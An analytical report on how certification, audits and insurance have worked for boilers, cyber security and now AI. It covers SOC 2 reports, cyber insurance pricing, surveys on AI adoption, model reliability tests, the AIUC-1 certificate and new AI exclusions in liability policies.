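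Some certifiers become lenient partly because buyers cannot tell them from strict ones. A woman choosing an implant could not test the gel, and would probably not buy enough implants in her life to learn which certifier to trust. The users of UL's label included fire insurers and local electrical inspectors, who had more expertise. They dealt with thousands of buildings, and could stop accepting the label if approved goods kept causing fires. Ordinary shoppers could benefit from the insurers' and inspectors' judgement without knowing anything about UL.

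Expert buyers do not always keep certifiers strict, because they may want something other than an accurate certificate. Many investors in mortgage bonds were professionals, but regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a generous rating was useful to them. The rating agencies also had valuable reputations and few competitors, which should have encouraged them to be careful. Airlines wanted a version of the 737 that their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training, so it had a reason to play down MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software.

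Weil's explanation of why UL stayed strict is therefore incomplete. Buyers who are at risk help keep a certifier honest if they, or experts acting for them, can recognise a false pass and have reason to reject it. When the risk falls mainly on outsiders, even well-informed buyers may not care whether the certifier is strict. This is why Weil doubts that UL's success would carry over to AI, where much of the risk falls on people who neither built nor used the system.

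## What did insurance and audits do for computer security?

Computer security is the closest precedent in software for the assurance now sold for AI. American businesses have been able to buy insurance against hacking since the late 1990s. Many refuse to buy software from a supplier that lacks a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security.

Cyber insurance pays for a company's own losses from an attack, such as the cost of restoring its systems, and for claims by people whose data the attackers stole. Demand grew after 2002, when California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people that their data had been stolen, and many of the people affected sued. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market. The hope was that insurers would spread good security in the way that fire insurance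 encourages people to install sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, which recounts this history, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers helped companies pay for attacks but did little to prevent them.

### How insurers judge a company's security

A company applying for cyber insurance usually fills in a questionnaire. Some insurers also scan the company's systems from outside, looking for servers without recent security updates or remote-access services left open to the internet. These scans are cheap, but they can't show whether the company's backups work or what an intruder could reach once inside. Insurers may also refuse cover unless the company has certain security controls. A common one is multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

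*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of documents that insurers filed with regulators in three American states between 2007 and 2017. The documents included 34 different questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. Almost all had questions about past incidents, and most had questions about tools such as firewalls and antivirus software. Only a few covered the applicant's computers and networks, and only one covered how much the applicant spent on security. Insurers generally asked whether the applicant had a written security policy, but not what it contained.

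Applicants can also give wrong answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Travelers said the manufacturer had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor login but had used it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack, whereas a boiler inspector would have checked the equipment before an accident.

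### Do premiums reward good security?

Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays much the same as before. The pricing schedules that insurers have filed partly support this. Of the 69 that Romanosky and colleagues analysed, 19 used a flat rate and 11 adjusted the price for things like size and industry but not for security. The other 39 took applicants' answers about security into account.

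One insurer set its flat rate by assuming that a small business had a 0.2% chance each year of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, leaving 35% of the premium for expenses and profit.

The more detailed schedules multiplied a base price by a series of factors. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, an earlier presentation of the study by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, reproduces several of the tables. In one, a company with $200 million in assets starts at $7,000 for $1 million of cover, and $10 million of cover costs 4.786 times as much, or about $33,500. Another table multiplies the price by 0.85 for a construction firm and 1.2 for a hospital. A third uses a factor of 0.8 to 0.9 for companies that have a written security policy and review it every year, and 1.1 to 1.2 for companies that do neither.

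If one insurer used all these tables, a company's answers about its written security policy could change the price by as much as its industry did. Some insurers also multiplied several security factors together, so premiums in this period took some account of security. But the discount for a written policy is small, and it rewards a document that a company could copy from a template. For the company with $200 million in assets, the best and worst factors produce premiums about $13,400 a year apart before the industry adjustment, which is too little to pay for another security specialist.

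The insurers had little idea what the factors should be. Many told regulators that they lacked reliable data on losses. Some copied competitors' prices, and one used ten years of trends from insurance for people who manage pension funds and other people's money.

Insurers also had commercial reasons not to investigate risks more closely. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light, and that a more demanding insurer risks losing business. In *Buyers Must Prepare and Beware*, Barrineau, Dos Santos and Shirley report that an unnamed insurer's representative said at a private meeting, "We're making a ton of money," and added that insurers were not then interested in improving their data on losses.

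Trout replies that insurers can improve security without accurate prices, because they can require controls such as multi-factor login as a condition of cover. A company that can't get insured without a control has a much stronger reason to adopt it than one offered a small discount.

### After the ransomware wave

Insurers began to use that power more widely after they lost money. Ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 far exceeded their expectations, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Multi-factor login, which few of the questionnaires filed up to 2017 had asked about, then became a usual minimum requirement. Trout and colleagues think that earlier pressure from reinsurers and oversight bodies could have spread it sooner and made the ransomware wave less severe. Insurers had little to gain from being the first to require it while they were competing for new customers.

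The insurer Chubb writes in its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) that claims per policy fell significantly between 2020 and 2022 among American customers of every size, and credits better security. But claims have since become more frequent among small and large customers, and the average cost of a claim has risen steeply for large ones, partly because of lawsuits and lost business.

Another insurer, Coalition (2026), has more encouraging figures for 2025, from more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. The last column multiplies the two changes together:

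| Type of claim | Change in number of claims per policy | Average loss | Change in average loss | Change in cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +3% | $116,000 | −19% | −17% |
| Break-ins to business email | +15% | $27,000 | −28% | −17% |
| Fraudulent money transfers | −18% | $141,000 | −14% | −29% |

Criminals' opening ransom demands rose by 47%, but 86% of the businesses that faced them refused to pay. Coalition attributes the refusals to working backups and plans for responding to attacks. This is plausible because a company that can restore its own files has less need to buy them back.

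These figures come from insurers that want to show their methods work, and they include no comparable group of uninsured companies. Like the boiler insurers and factory mutuals, cyber insurers probably shed some of their worst customers when they raised prices and demanded controls. Larger deductibles would also reduce claims, since companies don't claim for losses they must bear themselves.

*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by the security firm Sophos, reports that multi-factor login was missing where it mattered in 59% of the 661 incidents its teams had handled. This suggests that multi-factor login would have helped, but the evidence is much stronger if most companies that escaped attack had it. The figure also shows the weakness of asking only whether a company has multi-factor login, since some of these companies may have had it on other systems.

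The required controls probably reduced losses, and it is clearest how backups did so. Their effect on the number of attacks is less certain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack more than to prevent it. Coalition's results are consistent with this, since its customers had slightly more incidents in 2025 but lost less in each.

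### Why hacking is harder to insure than boilers

Criminals change their methods when their victims' defences improve, whereas boiler inspectors could rely on corrosion to work in much the same way from year to year. Once more companies could restore locked files from backups, criminals had more reason to steal the data as well and threaten to publish it, because backups don't help with stolen data. In 2025, 70% of Coalition's ransomware claims involved both locking and theft, and attacks with theft cost more than twice as much as those without.

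Loss records therefore go out of date quickly. They are also incomplete, because companies that suffer an attack often keep it quiet unless the law requires a report. Marten could show other engineers the corroded plates after a boiler explosion, but after a computer attack the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that these lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because people harmed by the attack might use it in court. An insurer can then pay thousands of claims without learning which safeguards would have prevented the attacks.

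Competition has kept insurers from sharing what they learn. Several large insurers did not set up a company to pool their claims data until 2021. The following year, Congress passed a law to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, two decades after California's law on data theft.

The largest difference from boiler insurance is that one flaw can hit many policyholders at once. A boiler explosion in Halifax did not make boilers burst in Leeds, so an insurer with thousands of boilers could predict its yearly losses fairly well. But companies in every country and industry use the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so an insurer can't escape this risk by signing up customers in different places.

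Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated how common such events are from insurance claims and a list of 24 past cyber catastrophes. They found that an event ten times as costly is only five to seven times less likely. On their estimate, an event 100 times the size of the largest in 2020–24 would cost $100 billion to $250 billion and happen about once in 206 years. A rough calculation gives the same answer. If the largest event of those five years was a once-in-five-years event, and each tenfold increase in size makes an event 6.4 times rarer, the interval is

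5 × 6.4 × 6.4 ≈ 205 years

Under this pattern, the cost of an event grows faster than its probability falls, so rare large events contribute more to the average yearly loss than common small ones. An insurer that has gone ten years without a large loss therefore still knows little about that average.

Trout and colleagues estimate that insurers cover 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, so the once-in-206-years event would cost them between $1 billion and $25 billion. The industry collects about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums. Insurers could probably survive the event, partly because others would bear most of the loss.

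### What a SOC 2 report tests

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A supplier first decides which of its products and systems the report will cover. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add other subjects such as privacy or availability. The supplier's managers then describe the system and list the controls they use to meet the institute's general criteria. To meet the criterion on limiting access, for example, they might say that the company closes employees' accounts on the day they leave.

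An independent accounting firm checks these claims. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor interviews staff, looks at settings and tests samples of records. Suppose 200 people left the supplier during the period and the supplier left ten of their accounts open, any one of which could let an intruder in. An auditor who checks 25 of the 200 has about a one in four chance of missing all ten.

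A SOC 2 auditor checks whether the supplier did what it said. SOC 2 does not require a test attack. The report may leave out the cloud company that runs the supplier's servers, and it covers nothing after the audit period. The audit firm KPMG, in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), advises customers to examine a report's scope, the rigour of its tests and its findings. Customers who ask only whether the supplier has a report learn little about any of these.

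The supplier also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. A careless audit is seldom discovered, because many suppliers with weak security go years without a serious attack, and a successful attack doesn't prove that the auditor was careless. Auditors also compete to produce reports quickly and cheaply, which gives them another reason to be careless. Many suppliers now use software that gathers the evidence and provides template policies.

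In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a company that sells such software, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies which relied on false reports could face lawsuits or action by regulators. The accusations are unproven, and even if true they would not show how common false reports are.

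The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement with the US Justice Department and admitted that it had reported a self-assessed security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later told the company that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena. The Defense Department kept relying on the old score because the consultant reported only to the contractor.

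### More sales, but how much more security?

A SOC 2 report helps a supplier to sell. Large companies often ask for one before they sign a contract, and a start-up without a reputation can use it to get past a purchasing department that would otherwise turn it away. But businesses were already buying online services before SOC 2 existed, so some of these sales probably come at the expense of suppliers without a report, and the reports may not have greatly increased the use of software.

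The effect of the audits on security is disputed. Preparing for an audit can lead a young company to close old accounts and restrict access for the first time, which probably prevents some break-ins. But a company can also buy template policies and pass the audit while changing little in practice. Simply comparing attacks on audited and unaudited suppliers would not show whether audits help, because audited suppliers tend to have larger customers and more valuable data, which attract more attackers. The evidence for the controls that insurers require is better, though it comes mostly from the insurers.

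Third parties benefit when a company keeps intruders out, but much less when it only limits its own losses. Chubb describes a small or medium-sized business whose security software largely stopped attackers from locking its files, but not from stealing health information and Social Security numbers belonging to more than four million people. Chubb's payment covered the business's costs but could not restore its customers' privacy. The $4.7 million payment included $2.4 million to notify the victims and $1.2 million for credit monitoring, or about 30 cents a person.

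Some of the harm falls on people with no claim. A cyberattack that stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks in 2025 affected more than 5,000 British organisations and cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Chubb. A supplier that lost orders would usually need its own insurance to recover the loss, but many policies cover only attacks on the policyholder's systems.

Insurers have limited their coverage most for the attacks that could do the widest damage. More than half of the policies that Romanosky and colleagues studied excluded war, military action or terrorism, and some excluded bodily injury. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers now also exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure. An insurer that will not pay for a poisoned water supply or a failed power grid has no financial reason to check how well its customers guard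 against causing one.

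## Is distrust holding back the use of AI?

Many people bought steam boilers, cars and online software before anyone inspected, rated or audited them. Some companies that sell assurance for AI argue that AI is different because many businesses will hold back until someone they trust vouches for it. Trout and colleagues support this with two surveys. In one, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. In the other, over 90% of respondents wanted insurance for AI risks. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells certificates and insurance for AI agents, so both surveys deserve a closer look.

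### What did the surveys ask?

The 60% figure comes from a yearly survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on using AI. Apotheker (2026), BCG's chief marketing officer, reported it in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, an article for the World Economic Forum. It describes 640 chief executives, mostly of companies with revenues above $500 million, rather than business leaders in general. It also appears in a sentence about AI agents, so it may not apply to other uses of AI. BCG's published slides, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), give the wording of many of the survey's questions, but not this one. The wording matters because a chief executive who had delayed one project for a month of extra testing might truthfully have said yes.

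The same survey also contains evidence that distrust isn't holding back investment in AI overall. Companies expected to double their spending on AI in 2026, from 0.8% of revenue to 1.7%, and 94% planned to keep investing even if AI didn't pay off within a year. When BCG asked all 2,360 respondents for their three biggest worries about AI, 41% chose a lack of control or understanding of its decisions and 38% chose technological failure. Fear of errors was common, and these companies were slowing some projects, but they still planned to spend much more on AI overall.

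The insurance figures come from *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. In February 2025 the association surveyed 600 people online, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. All influenced their organisation's choice of insurance, had bought or renewed a policy in the past three years, and already used generative AI at work.

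The survey asked respondents which AI risks they wanted their insurance to cover, so anyone who picked even one apparently counted towards the 90%. More than two-thirds also said they would pay at least 10% more for this cover. But they were answering a general question, not choosing a policy with stated terms, and Jia and colleagues call the result surprisingly high and advise caution. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said they would pay at least 10% more. Demand was strongest among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, which may be an early sign of adverse selection.

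This survey covered only companies that were using AI, so it can't show that a lack of insurance keeps other companies away from it. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms also believed that their existing policies covered AI risks. The most common obstacles to using AI were a shortage of skilled staff (36.5%) and problems with data (34.2%). Fear of errors and lack of insurance were not on the list of possible answers. Resistance from colleagues, employees or customers was on the list, and about 40% of respondents in Germany and France chose it. Some of that resistance was probably distrust, but some may have been fear of losing jobs.

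### Has AI spread without assurance?

More than a billion people now use AI, most of them without having seen any certificate for it. Jia and colleagues cite McKinsey surveys in which the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one part of their business rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. AIUC did not launch until July 2025 (Konrad 2025, *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*). Trout and colleagues themselves write that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025. Their figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but even a much smaller rise would be hard to reconcile with a general lack of trust.

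Companies have reasons besides distrust to hold back from using AI. According to Brady and Lichtenberg (2026), in *PwC's global chairman says most leaders have forgotten 'the basics'*, 56% of chief executives surveyed by the accounting and consulting firm PwC were getting "nothing" out of AI. Unreliability may be part of the reason, since employees who have to check everything an AI system produces will save little time. Companies with that problem need a better product, and a certificate would only confirm what they already know. Assurance can increase adoption only where AI is more reliable than buyers think.

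A lack of insurance could become a larger obstacle in future. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as almost forbidden, and often refuse to buy from uninsured suppliers. Many insurers have asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, and the regulators have mostly agreed. The shortage of terrorism insurance in 2002 suggests that these exclusions could stall some projects. But CSIS accepts that insurance is not much of a problem yet, because existing business policies are generally understood to cover AI.

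### Which uses are waiting?

AI budgets in medicine and finance do not clearly support the common claim that these fields are behind in using AI. In BCG's survey, banks and other financial institutions planned to spend 2.0% of revenue on AI in 2026, more than any industry except technology. Health care companies planned to spend 1.6%, close to the average, while industrial and real estate companies planned to spend 0.8%.

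The difference is clearer between tasks. In the Geneva Association's survey, the most common use of AI was writing internal reports and summaries, which a person can read before acting on them. Far fewer organisations let AI act alone. BCG's slides also include a 2025 survey of 2,102 people, carried out with MIT Sloan Management Review, in which only 10% said that AI systems had a lot of decision-making authority in their organisation. This figure doesn't show how much of the reluctance was due to distrust, since AI may not have been good enough for some of those decisions. But assurance is probably most useful where nobody checks the work and a mistake is hard to undo, as when an AI agent sends a payment.

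In medicine, the law can be a bigger obstacle to AI than buyers' distrust. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how physicians' oversight loosens in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From the 101st to the 500th patient, physicians review the system's decisions afterward. After that, they check a weekly sample.

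Suppose the physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate has a one in 20 chance of getting through 100 patients without an error. After 500 patients with no errors, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne, especially as Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. For a drug that could kill, regulators might want to rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 patients without an error.

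The staged review matters to Nolla's business as well as to safety. Its service costs from $4.99 a month, which would pay for very little of a doctor's time, so the company probably could not afford to have a physician approve every prescription for long. This assurance opened the market by satisfying the state, much as safety standards let high-pressure steam engines into French cities. Its value as evidence depends partly on how independent the reviewing physicians are of Nolla.

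Utah is also piloting the same approach for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot runs for a year (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026), so it is too early to know whether it is safe or how many patients want it.

### Why can't buyers see how reliable AI is?

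A company that tries out an AI system can get a fair idea of its average performance and still not know whether it will do the same task correctly twice. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on the same 226 questions about changes in land seen in satellite images. The results for five of them are below, with average scores calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Average score | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times |
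|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 154 | 49 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 42 | 100 | 84 |

A buyer comparing average scores would see no difference between GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash, but DeepSeek Flash was inconsistent on 49 questions and Astra on only 18. If a model always fails at a task, a single trial will reveal it, and the company can give that task to a person. But a model that fails one time in three will pass most single trials and then fail in use.

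*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found a similar difference between two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 engineering problems in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. The margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped, so a buyer who ran the test once could not have confidently told the models apart.

The best models are inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five could solve every group some of the time, so they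 were able to answer the questions they sometimes got wrong.

These failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But the test uses single questions, and an agent's mistakes can add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own errors will do better.

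It is disputed whether reliability is falling behind capability. Trout and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and others, as evidence that agents' capability is improving faster than their consistency and robustness. But AIUC's own analysis found that AI incidents fell by about 80% relative to use from 2023 to 2025, as its index of incidents roughly quadrupled while its index of use grew about twentyfold. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Both findings could be right if businesses are having fewer failures per task but giving AI tasks where failures do more damage.

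Rare failures are the hardest for a buyer to find. If an agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, a company that tests it on 1,000 payments has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A laboratory or insurer could run a much larger test and spread the cost over many customers. Without the results of such a test, the maker of a consistent agent may struggle to charge more than the maker of an erratic one, as in the market for lemons.

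### How much adoption could assurance add?

AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of American economic output depends on insurers helping to build trust and reduce losses. The company had raised $15 million by July 2025 to sell certificates and insurance, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

Its calculation starts from an American economy of $30 trillion, which would grow to $36.6 trillion in ten years at 2% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI could add up to 5.4% to that, or nearly $2 trillion. The IMF's estimate depends partly on how well prepared a country is for AI, and the United States scores 0.77 out of 1. AIUC assumed that the score would be 0.71 if insurers did badly and 0.79 if they did well, and that the gain from AI would change in proportion:

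(0.79 − 0.71) ÷ 0.77 × 5.4% × $36.6 trillion ≈ $205 billion

This is the difference in the size of the economy in the tenth year, about 0.5% of output. The calculation doesn't measure the effect of insurance, because AIUC chose the two scores itself. If insurers could move the score only from 0.76 to 0.78, the result would be $51 billion. AIUC treats the change as an improvement in regulation and ethics, which makes up a quarter of the score. The 0.08 difference between the two scores is about a third of that quarter's full range, which is a lot to credit to insurers.

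In AIUC's pessimistic scenario, the United States gets 92% of the gain that the IMF expects, so AIUC's assumptions, even if right, don't imply that distrust is holding back most uses of AI. Assurance could make a bigger difference in particular markets, especially for agents that act without supervision and for uses that need a regulator's permission. It may also help young companies without a reputation, although some founders told Konrad that they feared a "new racket" they would have to pay for. As with SOC 2 reports, companies with a certificate would probably take some of their extra sales from competitors without one.

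## What do AI certificates and insurance policies cover?

AIUC's certificate, named AIUC-1 after the standard behind it, covers particular AI agents rather than the whole company that sells them. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, announced in May 2026 that it had earned one (Fieldguide, 2026). BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, did the same in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). In October, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 joined AIUC to offer a related certificate, which the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

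Most published detail about AI certificates and insurance comes from companies that sell, audit or earn commission on them. These companies probably describe what a certificate or policy contains accurately, because a customer could check, but their claims about how well it works are less trustworthy.

### What AIUC-1 tests

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary by a company that sells AI testing tools, lists 49 controls in the version of January 2026:

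| Category | Controls | What outsiders must test |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Nothing specified |
| Security | 9 | Resistance to hostile inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, and other risks the company has listed, each at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts and misuse of software tools, each at least every three months |
| Accountability | 15 | Nothing specified |
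| Society | 2 | Nothing specified |

The two controls under "society" require guardrails against severe risks. One covers the use of the agent in cyberattacks, and the other covers catastrophic misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In LatticeFlow's paraphrase, the company must both implement and document these guardrails. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* has "implement or document", which might let a company that built its agent on someone else's model just describe the guardrails that came with that model. Neither version mentions an outside test.

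The standard therefore requires an outsider to test every three months whether an AI agent gives angry replies, but not whether it would help someone make nerve gas. Some testers may try such requests anyway when they test for hostile inputs or dangerous advice. The omission also matters less for an accounting agent than for a general-purpose model, since someone who wanted help with a weapon would have little reason to ask accounting software. But because of this omission, an AIUC-1 certificate provides almost no evidence about the severe risks of the underlying model.

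The testing is much more thorough for everyday failures. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against the standard, describes a review of the agent's code, settings and logs, followed by thousands of adversarial prompts. As with Utah's prescriptions, a clean record leaves some doubt, because the true failure rate could still be about 0.1% after 3,000 such prompts without a failure. Ordinary customers would probably see fewer failures because they are less hostile than testers, but a determined attacker may try something that was not in the test.

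The retests improve on a SOC 2 report, which covers only a past period. But a company could still change the model its agent runs on the day after a test and not be tested again for almost three months.

### Who checks the agent?

Schellman was the first audit firm approved to assess companies against AIUC-1. Its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards. They then help the applicant fix those gaps, and they run the technical tests, which include checks for data leaks. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

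Schellman stresses that it only assesses and does not advise, but AIUC coaches applicants and then tests them against its own standard. The applicant pays, and AIUC earns more if more companies seek and get the certificate. Applicants can also choose their auditor, since BSI, the British standards body, offers audits of the operational controls. A strict auditor could therefore lose work to a lenient one, as in Gujarat. In Fieldguide's announcement of its certificate, Schellman's chief executive praised the company's testing as some of the most rigorous the firm had seen. The praise may be accurate, but appearing in clients' publicity gives an auditor another reason to keep them happy.

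If a certificate is wrong, customers and anyone else the agent harms bear most of the loss, while AIUC and the auditor risk their reputations. Where AIUC has also arranged insurance for the agent, the insurer could lose money, so it has a reason to want strict tests. This makes AIUC-1 closer to the early UL, which insurers helped to fund, than TRUSTe's privacy seal was. How close it is depends on how many certified companies buy the insurance and how much of each loss it would cover.

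### ISO/IEC 42001 and UL

A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 even if no one outside the company has tested its AI. The standard, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have a policy for managing AI, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, decide how to deal with those risks, and review whether its measures are working. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was certified in January 2025.

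Two companies could meet the standard while accepting very different levels of danger, as long as each had assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. The certificate can assure a buyer that somebody at the supplier is responsible for AI risks, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular system will give a wrong answer.

Companies also pay for their own ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but their certifiers are supervised more closely than AIUC-1 auditors. Three national bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, have accredited BSI to certify companies against the standard. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* outlines the rules that certifiers must follow, including how to calculate audit time and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. A careless certifier could lose its accreditation, but it would not usually have to compensate people harmed by a certified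 company's AI.

UL Solutions, the commercial company that grew out of UL, rates how openly developers describe their AI models and assesses products that have AI built in. UL also publishes UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles that requires the maker to present a complete argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence, for an independent assessor to examine. Manufacturers pay for the assessments, as they do for UL's electrical tests. The transparency rating is the least like the electrical tests, because a developer can openly describe a model that is dangerous.

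### Insurance for AI that underperforms

Munich Re, the German reinsurer that has owned Hartford Steam Boiler since 2009, began insuring the performance of AI systems in 2018. The seller of an AI system promises its customers a measurable level of performance. Munich Re's specialists examine the system and estimate how likely it is to fall short, and Munich Re pays if it does.

Suppose a software company promises a shop that its system will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. Over a year, the shop receives 2,000 fraudulent payments averaging $200 each, and the system catches 1,840, or 92%. That is 60 fewer than promised, so the insurance would pay $12,000. The shop still bears the $20,000 lost on the 100 payments that the system could miss under the promise.

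This is close to boiler insurance, but it works only where both sides can agree in advance on how to define and count failures. They can do that for fraud detection, though few people would know how to write such a promise for an agent that answers emails, books travel and edits files.

In May 2025 several insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where separate insurers share risks, began backing policies designed by Armilla, a Canadian start-up. The policies cover legal costs and damages when someone sues a company over harm from its AI. According to the Financial Times, they would pay only if the AI had performed below initial expectations, for example if a chatbot's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%.

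That condition matters because a chatbot that is right 95% of the time gives 50,000 wrong answers in a million. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his flight. Armilla's chief executive said the policy would have covered this if the chatbot had been performing worse than expected. The airline would have had to pay the compensation itself if the chatbot had been making its usual number of mistakes.

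Two other start-ups sell broader protection against lawsuits. Testudo, which also works with Lloyd's insurers, covers claims such as copyright infringement against companies that use AI to generate text, images or code. AIUC covers losses caused by AI agents, such as when they give false answers or leak data. AIUC has advertised limits of up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million, though many customers will buy less coverage.

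Start-ups like these usually design and price the policies, while established insurers pay the claims. A start-up that earns commission on each sale has less to lose from a bad risk than the insurer does, unless its pay also depends on how the policies perform. The insurer therefore has to check the start-up's judgement as well as the customer's AI.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, need far more cover than these policies offer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case brought by authors. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy policies with limits in the billions for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers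 cooperate on data, standards and tests.

### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Most insurance coverage for AI comes from policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. The industry calls this silent coverage. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the mixture gives off a poisonous gas that injures the customer. If the customer sues, the shop's general liability policy would normally cover the claim even if the insurer didn't know the shop used a chatbot, because the policy pays for injuries the shop is responsible for.

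Insurers may be underestimating this exposure. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a business that uses AI only to draft letters can manage it adequately without rules for agents.

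Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions to their liability policies. Verisk, the company that publishes the forms, described them for Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes claims such as defamation.
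- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a company's products and finished work.

If the hardware shop's policy had the first form attached, it would not cover the customer's injury. If it had only the second, the insurer would still pay for the injury but would not pay for defamation by the chatbot. None of the forms applies to cyber insurance or to the professional liability policies that pay for bad advice. Some insurers have written their own exclusions for policies that the forms don't apply to. W. R. Berkley drafted one for professional and directors' liability policies that excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI.

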